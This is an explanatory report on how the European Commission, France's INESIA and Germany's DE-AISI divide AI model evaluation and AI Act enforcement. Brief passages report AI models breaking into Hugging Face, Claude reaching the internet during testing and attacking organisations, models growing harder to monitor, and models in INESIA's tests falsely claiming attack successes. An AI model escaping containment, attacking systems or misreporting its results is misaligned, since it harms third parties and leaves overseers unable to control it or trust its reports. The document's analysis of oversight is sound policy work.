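# Dual representation of the European Union and its member states in international AI evaluation cooperation

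## The Commission, France and the international network of AI evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of public bodies that test advanced AI models and try to agree on how to do it well. Its members are nine countries and the European Union, which the European Commission represents. France, an EU member state, is one of the nine and so has its own seat alongside the Union's. The Commission alone enforces the EU's rules on the most versatile AI models, but France has had an institute that evaluates advanced AI, INESIA, since January 2025. In June 2026 Germany decided to set up a similar institute, DE-AISI.

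### What evaluators do and what regulators do

EU law distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models". Under the current definition, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

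Some of these models are classed as having "systemic risk". The term covers large-scale harm, for instance to public health or public security, that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread through everything other firms build on them. Providers of these models have extra duties, including evaluating them.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. Following the guide, the tester writes down why the question matters and exactly which ability to measure. The tester then chooses tasks that are neither so easy that every model passes nor so widely published that the model may have seen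 the answers in training. Next, the tester fixes the wording of the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring method. In the automated tests that the guide covers, a computer grades the answers, often using a second language model. After the run, someone should read at least a sample of the transcripts, because a low score may only mean that the model misunderstood the instructions or refused to answer.

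The guide leaves out several other kinds of test. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards. Agentic evaluations give the model tools and long tasks. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it.

Testing a model takes judgement, because a prompt that suits it badly will make it look weaker than it is. Testers therefore try out prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do, a step known as capability elicitation. Chance also affects scores. Canada's AI safety institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Two competent institutes can easily get different results from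 the same model, which is a good reason for governments to compare methods.

Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, uses the British institute to show that even a careful test doesn't oblige anyone to act on its result. The institute can find a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for another round of testing. Its access depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and Wählisch adds that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may put its future access at risk.

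As a regulator, the Commission can order the providers of certain AI systems to give it access, inspect their premises and fine them under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Regulators may also run evaluations, and a test first run for scientific purposes can later be used as evidence in a case. A footnote in the Network's guide refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires companies to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS expected that the Commission might draw on the Network's work when preparing that code, provided the work was mature enough in time.

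### How the AI Act divides enforcement

Article 88 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Act's references to the AI Office are legally references to the Commission.

National regulators, by contrast, oversee most AI systems. Each member state has to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026.

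Some powers have since shifted from national authorities to the Commission. The July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI also gives the AI Office sole competence over two groups of AI systems: those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the change took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office now normally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a national authority still supervises a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model. The first group has exceptions, including systems provided by police forces, border agencies and banks.

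Under Article 2(3), which no amendment has changed, the Act also does not affect member states' competences in national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) base part of their case for a German institute on this in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. They point out that the Act's notion of systemic risk concerns the Union market and harm that spreads at scale, not how exposed any single country is. A government therefore has a reason to test how a new model could affect its own power grid, which the Commission's enforcement work does not obviously cover.

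### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network originated in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union endorsed the statement at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They praised the new public institutes for AI safety and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Three of the ten countries, France, Germany and Italy, are EU member states.

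Only two of those four became members. CSIS says Germany and Italy were potential members at the time of the Seoul summit, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, would be the last member to join for the time being.

| | Seoul Statement, May 2024 | Founding members, November 2024 | Member list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | yes | yes (as "European Commission") | yes |
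| France | yes | yes | yes |
| Germany | yes | no | no |
| Italy | yes | no | no |
| Kenya | no | yes | yes |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | yes | yes | yes |

The ten founders met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the American institute as first chair, according to its parent agency, NIST. There they agreed on the *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the group was originally called. It describes the members as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum, and lists four fields of work: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries from all regions.

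It is hard to find a legal obligation in the text, which is written in the language of intention, and the founders do not seem to have wanted one. The members "plan" to work towards common best practices for testing, and this work "may include" joint testing exercises and sharing results from domestic tests, "as appropriate". They set their priorities "in line with our mandates". No member promised to run a particular test, hand over a result or accept another member's findings. The founders also did not write down how the Network takes decisions or admits new members.

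The mission statement lists the "European Commission" as a member, between Canada and France, whereas the Seoul Statement and all the later lists use "European Union". If the seat belongs to the Commission, its holder is one public body with technical staff, much like the other members. A seat held by the Union can more easily be read as representing all 27 member states, including France. The founders may have meant nothing by the difference in wording.

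A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the group replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and, to some extent, changed its purpose. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation and announced that the UK would act as Network Coordinator.

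Much of the work since then has been about method. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, the members agreed that testers should state their aims in advance, report their uncertainty and make their work repeatable. They had not settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the ability under test could lead to real-world harm. This matters in practice because a regulator can hardly judge systemic risk without such an account, though a tester comparing scores on public benchmarks can manage without one.

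### Germany's place in 2026

The membership did not change in the first half of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports on a July meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members, and Germany is not one of them.

Germany may not stay outside the network for long. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create DE-AISI, and a small core team drawn from two existing federal agencies was at work by early August. Pralle and colleagues infer from German joint statements with Britain and France that the institute is to join the international network, and they report that it was already in contact with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes an agreement between the two countries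 under which INESIA and DE-AISI will cooperate. All of this suggests that Germany intends to join. If it gets a seat, the network will have three members from the EU, two of them states whose regulators have no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

### Two seats and three questions

The Commission and France hold two of the network's ten seats for now. The Commission is a regulator, and France is bound by the law it enforces. The other 26 member states have no seat of their own. France joined before it had a dedicated institute, as INESIA was created on 31 January 2025, two months after the San Francisco meeting. In 2024, however, its national metrology laboratory and its computer science institute, Inria, already had a partnership to develop tests for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*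 calls France the first EU member state to join, which leaves open the possibility that others will follow.

The Commission and France contribute to the network separately. When members wrote a series of articles on open problems in 2026, the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office and France's INESIA each published their own. The AI Office's article covered the risks a test should address, and INESIA's discussed what to prioritise when time, computing power and staff are short.

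Suppose INESIA tests a model sold throughout the Union and finds that it gives real help to people attacking hospital computers.

Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, only the Commission can order the company to repair the model. A French market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to act where the authority's own work requires it, but neither that authority nor INESIA can issue the order itself.

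Whether INESIA may run the test at all is a separate question. Article 88 reserves supervision and enforcement to the Commission and does not mention research or measurement. France and Germany have evidently concluded that this leaves room for national testing, though their doing it does not prove that every form of it is lawful. Confidentiality is also a concern, because a company that voluntarily lets a national institute test its model will want to know who may receive the results. The Canadian institute suggests that testers could share sensitive findings, such as methods that defeat a model's safeguards, with trusted bodies including the Network's members, one of which, the Commission, can open proceedings against the company.

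Dual representation also raises the question of who may speak for Europe. INESIA might present a finding to the Network while the AI Office, having tested the same model, reports something milder. If the members are only comparing methods, the disagreement is useful and no one need ask which result is Europe's. But the Network's founders also wanted shared approaches to interpreting tests, and deciding which score should cause alarm is already close to making policy. At least one member openly brings national aims to the Network. NIST (2026) wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. If the other members asked for the European view, two delegations could claim to give it.

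## What the Commission alone may do about general-purpose AI models

The Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models covers only Chapter V of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of these models' providers. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* reproduces the full wording. Only the Commission may check whether providers meet those duties and make them comply if they do not. A public body might want to do much with a model that this power does not cover.

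An online guide to the Act from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sorts the duties by type of model. Providers normally have to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. If the model has a free and open-source licence and no systemic risk, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the summary. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes that a model has the abilities that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

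Under Article 88, the Commission entrusts this work to its AI Office without prejudice to "the division of competences between Member States and the Union". This reservation belongs to the sentence about the AI Office, so it does not create an exception to the Commission's exclusive power. It only rules out the argument that creating a specialised office transferred to the Union a matter, such as national security, that the treaties leave to the member states.

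### The powers, step by step

Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers meet their duties and whether signatories keep to the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show how they comply. Signing earns a company some trust, and the Commission announced in guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute that it would concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms in its recitals that signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Article 89 also gives firms that build on a model the right to complain about its provider.

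Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. At least a simple majority of the panel must support the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs for its task. The provider must not reply with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material.

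According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies, if the information gathered so far is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the AI Board. As Marcelin explains, the Board has one representative per member state. National governments can therefore comment on a planned evaluation but cannot veto it.

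To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to the model, or through other means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can extend to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot follow what the testers are doing.

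Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the Union. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares one possible outcome to a settlement in EU competition law: the provider offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, which ends the matter.

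Christoph describes these powers as an escalating sequence, but the Commission does not always have to follow it in order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the rules. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, which the Act borrows from the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must follow more detailed safeguards before it imposes a fine. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the file, partly through outside lawyers and experts who have agreed to keep it confidential. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts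 this period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules for these providers, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

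The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What national authorities keep

A market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to act against a model's provider under Article 88(2) if the request is necessary and proportionate to the authority's own tasks. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) requires the AI Office to provide that information.

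The Future of Life Institute sees another possible route, though it treats this reading as unconfirmed. A member of the public could complain about a model to a national authority, which must take complaints into account and could pass the matter on with a request under Article 88(2). All these routes go through market surveillance authorities, so an evaluation institute such as INESIA or DE-AISI cannot use them in its own name.

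Member states also remain responsible for national security, under Article 2(3), and for supervising most AI systems, although the omnibus reduced their share. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council gave coherence as a reason for this change, arguing that the AI Office already supervises the model and so should also supervise the systems its developer builds on it. The Office's competence now extends to other companies in the developer's corporate group, but it covers a system's users only if they belong to the provider's group. An unrelated employer or hospital using the system remains under national supervision.

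The exceptions are wide enough that the identity of the developer does not settle every case.

| AI system | Supervisor under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Chatbot from a sister company of the model's developer | AI Office |
| Assistant built into a very large search engine, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| Model developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authority |
| Model developer's own system inside a medical device | National authority |
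| Model developer's own system to help judges apply the law | National authority |
| System that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office has some powers over the systems it supervises that it lacks over models. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, whereas Articles 91 to 93, on models, contain no right of entry. The omnibus also lets national authorities help the AI Office in supervising these systems, by investigating in their own territory at its request and by lending it experts. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the AI Office must tell it within four months whether it will act. A request about a model under Article 88(2) has no such deadline, because the omnibus left Articles 88 to 94 unchanged.

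### Does exclusivity rule out national testing?

One could argue from this arrangement that national institutes may not evaluate general-purpose models at all, because evaluating a model means supervising its provider and the Act reserves supervision to the Commission. If that were right, much of INESIA's work would be unlawful, and Germany would be setting up a body that could not do its job.

Article 88 of the Act reserves only the supervision of Chapter V to the Commission, under a heading about the obligations of providers. The best support for a broader reading is recital 31 of the recent omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council wrote that the Commission has "exclusive competence as regards general-purpose AI models", without mentioning Chapter V. Taken literally, this wording would reserve every official act concerning a model to the Commission, so a ministry could not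 even try out a model before buying it.

The drafters were much more likely summarising, because they were explaining a change to the rules on AI systems, named Article 88 as the source of the competence, and did not amend it. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot add a prohibition to it.

The claim that evaluating a model means supervising its provider is stronger than the institutes might like. The Act lists evaluation among the Commission's supervisory tools, and the AI Office can use it to investigate a systemic risk without suspecting a breach. National institutes do similar work. A team from the AI Office and a team from INESIA could give the same model the same tasks with the same settings.

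Still, the same experiment can have different legal effects depending on who runs it. When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it can demand access and fine a provider that refuses, and the result can lead to measures under Article 93. An institute running a voluntary test cannot compel access or impose fines, and its results do not lead to Article 93 measures. Providers of models with systemic risk are also legally required to evaluate them, and researchers and firms that build on models do so for their own purposes, but none of them is supervising anyone.

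Public authority distinguishes a state body from a private tester, but the argument applies to the state body only when it uses that authority, for example by compelling access or ruling on whether a company has complied. The argument therefore supports only the narrower rule that a member state may not, as an authority, check whether the provider of a general-purpose model meets its duties under Chapter V.

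There is a practical reason to want a wider rule. Christoph points out that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply with uneven resources. If 27 institutes each ran their own tests and issued their own public warnings, some of that fragmentation could return even if none of them issued orders. This is a serious argument for coordination but a weak one for a ban, since a company can decline voluntary testing and inconsistent results are a poor reason to forbid measurement.

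### Four hard cases

Suppose a national institute downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can obtain, and tests on its own computers whether the model can find flaws in hospital software. The institute asks the provider for nothing and uses no power that a university lacks. If the model also has a free and open-source licence and no systemic risk, its provider has no duty under Chapter V to evaluate it, so the test cannot be a check on compliance with such a duty. The result might suggest that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but the Commission would make that decision. This easy case is enough to refute the argument from exclusivity in its general form.

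Publishing a finding is more delicate. An institute might report that a model gives expert help with breaking into computer networks when the provider has assured the public that its safeguards prevent this. Although the institute has published only a measurement, anyone who reads both statements will suspect that the provider assessed the risk badly, which could breach its duties under Article 55.

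If the institute announced that the company had infringed Article 55, however, a state body would be giving a verdict that the Act reserves to the Commission. The company would also have had none of the protections of the Commission's procedure, such as the 21 days to reply or access to the file. Phrases like "inadequate safeguards" are ambiguous because they can be either technical or legal. An institute would be wise to report the test, the result and the uncertainty, and to leave out the legal label.

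The finding also does not oblige the Commission to act. The AI Office has opened separate complaint channels for models and for the AI systems under its exclusive competence, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. But Article 89 gives the right to complain about a model's provider to firms that build on the model. An institute does not need that right to send in its findings.

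A national law that compelled access would create the sharpest conflict, and governments have a motive to pass one. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. An EU member state might respond to a similar refusal with a law that let its institute demand a model's weights to look for systemic risks, and that fined providers who did not comply. That law would copy Article 92 at national level, so the argument from exclusivity would succeed against it. Calling the work research would not help, because the state would still be compelling providers to submit to an investigation of the risks that Chapter V obliges them to control.

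Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with national authorities as well as with the Commission, but only when an authority is exercising powers it already has under the Act. The government therefore cannot rely on it for the missing power.

A statute with a different purpose might still be lawful. If a government needs to know whether a model endangers its military networks, it can invoke Article 2(3), though the courts would have to decide whether the purpose was really national security. Other laws can also entitle public bodies to information. Recital 36 of the omnibus confirms that authorities protecting fundamental rights keep whatever power they have to request information directly from companies, so the legislators evidently did not think the Act had displaced every other official demand for information. But those authorities have their own laws to enforce, unlike an institute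 that only evaluates models.

In the last case, the Commission itself appoints staff from a national institute to evaluate a model under Article 92. Its exclusive powers don't prevent this, because the experts work on its behalf. The Commission may well need outside experts. Before its powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified outside evaluators as small.

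For AI systems, the omnibus expressly allows the AI Office to appoint experts from national authorities. Article 92, which covers general-purpose AI models, refers only to independent experts. A civil servant can still meet that condition, because the experts must be independent of AI companies.

Before appointing an expert, the European Commission has to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An institute that has tested a company's models under a voluntary access agreement may have such a contract. The Commission need not reject the expert because of it, but the experience that makes institute staff worth appointing could still count against them. A government's shareholding in an AI company could also count against them.

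The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, from the scientific panel or by public procurement. All of them must keep the sensitive information they receive confidential, so a French tester who had examined a model for the Commission could not simply take the results back to INESIA or present them to the Network.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to request information from companies under Article 91. By late August 2026 it had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

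In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents involving their models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

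According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Unlike a capability test, these questions are supervisory, because they concern the companies' conduct as much as the models' abilities.

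In mid-October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By the spokesperson's account, the Commission was still using Article 91 and had not opened formal proceedings.

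Some groups want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about their own test results.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers have questioned whether it applies to events that happened during testing. If it does not, the Commission lacks power over some of the most worrying behaviour that has occurred. Bloomberg's sources suggested, however, that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment in internal research. The Commission's exclusive power covers only the enforcement of Chapter V, so it would not extend to behaviour outside the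 Act, and a member state could apply its ordinary law against computer intrusion without infringing it.

The AI Office is looking into closer forms of testing. On 27 November it published the European Commission's *Call for participants*, inviting experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", which gives qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could examine incident records and models used only within the company, which testers cannot see through a public interface. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

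Many questions remain open, including how long evaluators should stay and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their report. The AI Office is also asking who should grade the evaluators, and mentions a regulator, such as itself, as one possibility.

Martino Lena doubts that access will be enough, because providers still set many of the criteria for judging their models safe. For example, when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another tester could reasonably score the same transcript as a failure. Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare and contest them.

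The AI Office's working definition requires embedded evaluators to be qualified, independent and external to the provider. It does not require them to be from the private sector, so staff of a national institute could meet the definition.

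## Public evaluation bodies without enforcement powers

France and Germany have each given state bodies the job of testing advanced AI models, but no power over the companies that make them. A usable definition of such a body has four conditions: it belongs to the state or acts for it, testing advanced AI is one of its main jobs, it cannot compel a company to do anything, and it does not decide whether a company has broken the law.

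A body can meet one of the last two conditions without meeting the other. A conformity assessment body, for example, checks a product against legal requirements and issues a certificate that the maker may need before selling it. It cannot fine anyone, but its decision has legal force, so it falls outside the definition.

A public evaluation institute can have influence without being a regulator. Wählisch points out that companies can cite government tests in their own reports on a model without revealing what the testers found or whether the institute thought the company's response was adequate. An institute's name can therefore help sell a model that worried the institute's staff, which is a reason to be careful about publicity.

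Few public bodies in the EU seem to meet the definition. Wählisch's September 2026 list of existing institutes included the EU's and only one from a member state, France, though the list may be incomplete. Spain has a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, but it supervises compliance with the AI Act. Italy has given the Act's national tasks to its digital and cybersecurity agencies. The Dutch data protection authority coordinates oversight of algorithms. Any of these authorities could also test advanced models, but would do so as a regulator.

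### France: four organisations under one name

INESIA has no enforcement powers, but it is only loosely a "body" because the French government set it up without creating a new legal entity. According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, it brings together researchers and engineers from four existing organisations: ANSSI itself, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; LNE, the national metrology laboratory; and PEReN, a government office with technical expertise in digital regulation.

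Two parts of the government steer the group. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) belongs to the economy ministry. The SGDSN is responsible for security and the DGE for industry, so a finding that embarrasses a French AI company could matter to them in different ways.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract, employ anyone or go to court in its own name. If an AI company agrees to let INESIA test an unreleased model, one of its members or the French state has to sign the agreement. The company will then want to know whether the confidentiality promise also binds the other members and the two steering departments.

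France could start with people who already had equipment and experience. LNE (2025) reports more than 15 years of work on measuring AI and more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics.

LNE lists three missions for INESIA from its launch in January 2025: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. In December 2026, ANSSI similarly described INESIA as studying how advanced AI behaves, developing ways to test it, helping to apply regulation and trying to limit large-scale risks.

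A body can help apply a rule and still meet the definition. If INESIA designs a test and a market surveillance authority uses it in a case, the authority makes the decision and is responsible for it. INESIA would no longer meet the definition if the authority had to adopt INESIA's result, because INESIA would then in effect be ruling on compliance.

INESIA's funding is harder to trace. LNE says France 2030, the state's investment plan, supports INESIA, but gives no amount. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. That programme is also part of France 2030 and covers much the same subject, but Inria runs it in its own role as an agency for digital research programmes, so the sum should not be taken for INESIA's budget.

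### INESIA's first published evaluations

INESIA presented its work at a scientific meeting on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes this as the institute's first published work and as politically motivated. France is far behind the United States and China in building models and hopes to have influence in AI security instead.

The work has four strands. The first two, on cybersecurity and on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), measure how much models can contribute to a cyberattack. The third measures how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models provide. The fourth, on information manipulation, measures the positions expressed in models' answers about narratives that circulate in public debate.

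ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the cybersecurity work in their own names. ANSSI explains that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks. These abilities could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly.

*L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes three of the tests. One concerned flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Another involved a forged signature. In the third, AI models took control of the ventilation fans in a replica of a road tunnel. An attacker who did this in a real tunnel could endanger people during a fire, because the fans clear the smoke.

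The models performed unevenly and claimed successes they had not achieved. A tester who relied on a model's own account of an attack would overestimate what the model had done. With a replica tunnel, the testers can check whether the fans actually changed speed. The false claims also limit what an unskilled attacker could do with such a model, since the attacker might not notice that an attack had failed.

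ANSSI's summary of the meeting names no models and gives no scores, but it does describe the purpose of the work, which is to help the French state adapt its response to AI risks to national security. The work informs security recommendations, including advice on deploying AI agents, and helps detect foreign information manipulation. At European level, it supports the application of the AI Act. None of these uses requires INESIA to give orders to AI companies.

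The lack of enforcement powers matters most for the work on information manipulation. A body steered by the defence secretariat is measuring which political narratives AI models accept or reject. If it could also order companies to change their models' answers, the companies would have good reason to fear censorship. Without that power, it can publish measurements that others are free to repeat and dispute. Companies may still feel pressure when a government publishes such results, so it helps if the institute also publishes its questions and scoring rules.

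For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods and develop "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, so that it can attack models to find their weaknesses without depending on foreign expertise. It also wants closer ties with other French evaluators and more technical cooperation with the Network.

Another of INESIA's aims for 2027 is to follow the diagnosis of AI incidents. This is close to the work of the Commission, whose AI Office receives providers' reports of serious incidents. INESIA can study what went wrong, but it has no comparable right to receive the reports. Its analysis will depend on public information, what companies choose to tell it and what other authorities may lawfully share.

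### Germany: a non-regulatory institute with regulators at its core

Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June 2026 to found DE-AISI. The government had set up the council a year earlier to respond to crises. According to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026), a news agency report published by Die Zeit that day, the institute's first tasks are to pool the state's capacity to analyse what modern models can do, exchange more with similar institutes abroad and work towards common standards. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, had previously done some of this work.

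Germany's AI safety institute, DE-AISI, started in Berlin on 31 August. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the digital and interior ministries set it up together. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, while the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications, covers safety more broadly. The two agencies are examining leading models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for the risk that people could lose control of powerful systems.

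For now the institute is "virtual", with a core formed from these two agencies and no permanent structure of its own. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), which summarises the digital ministry's announcement, stresses that DE-AISI is not a regulatory authority. It evaluates models, analyses their effects on security and advises the federal government.

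Outside groups had asked for this separation. *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register by the German nonprofit Kira, called for an independent scientific institute that would not be a regulator.

The institute's scope is less settled. Pralle and colleagues read the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase in which DE-AISI will cover more subjects and have more capacity. It is to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and share security-relevant findings with business and civil society.

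Opinions also differ on how broad the mandate should eventually be. Wählisch contrasts the digital industry association Bitkom, which wants a narrow research mandate focused on threats from the most advanced models, with researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who would include privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. The narrow mandate is easier to reconcile with the Commission's role. Many of the subjects in the broader one already have regulators, and a company might find it hard to tell whether a conversation was scientific or the start of an investigation.

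Pralle and colleagues see the same danger. A developer deciding whether to give DE-AISI access to an unreleased model needs to know whether the institute could later take on regulatory tasks. If the mandate is unclear, developers may refuse access even if the institute has done nothing wrong.

The paper also argues that DE-AISI should not limit itself to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes could help someone design a dangerous pathogen even though it cannot write a letter or hold a conversation. Such a model may not count as a general-purpose model, in which case the Commission's exclusive power would not cover it. A national institute could fill that gap. But the paper warns against stretching "frontier AI" so far that the institute loses its focus.

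The German government has not chosen a permanent legal form, and in July 2026 it told parliament that it could not yet give details. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited liability company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. It would be modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation.

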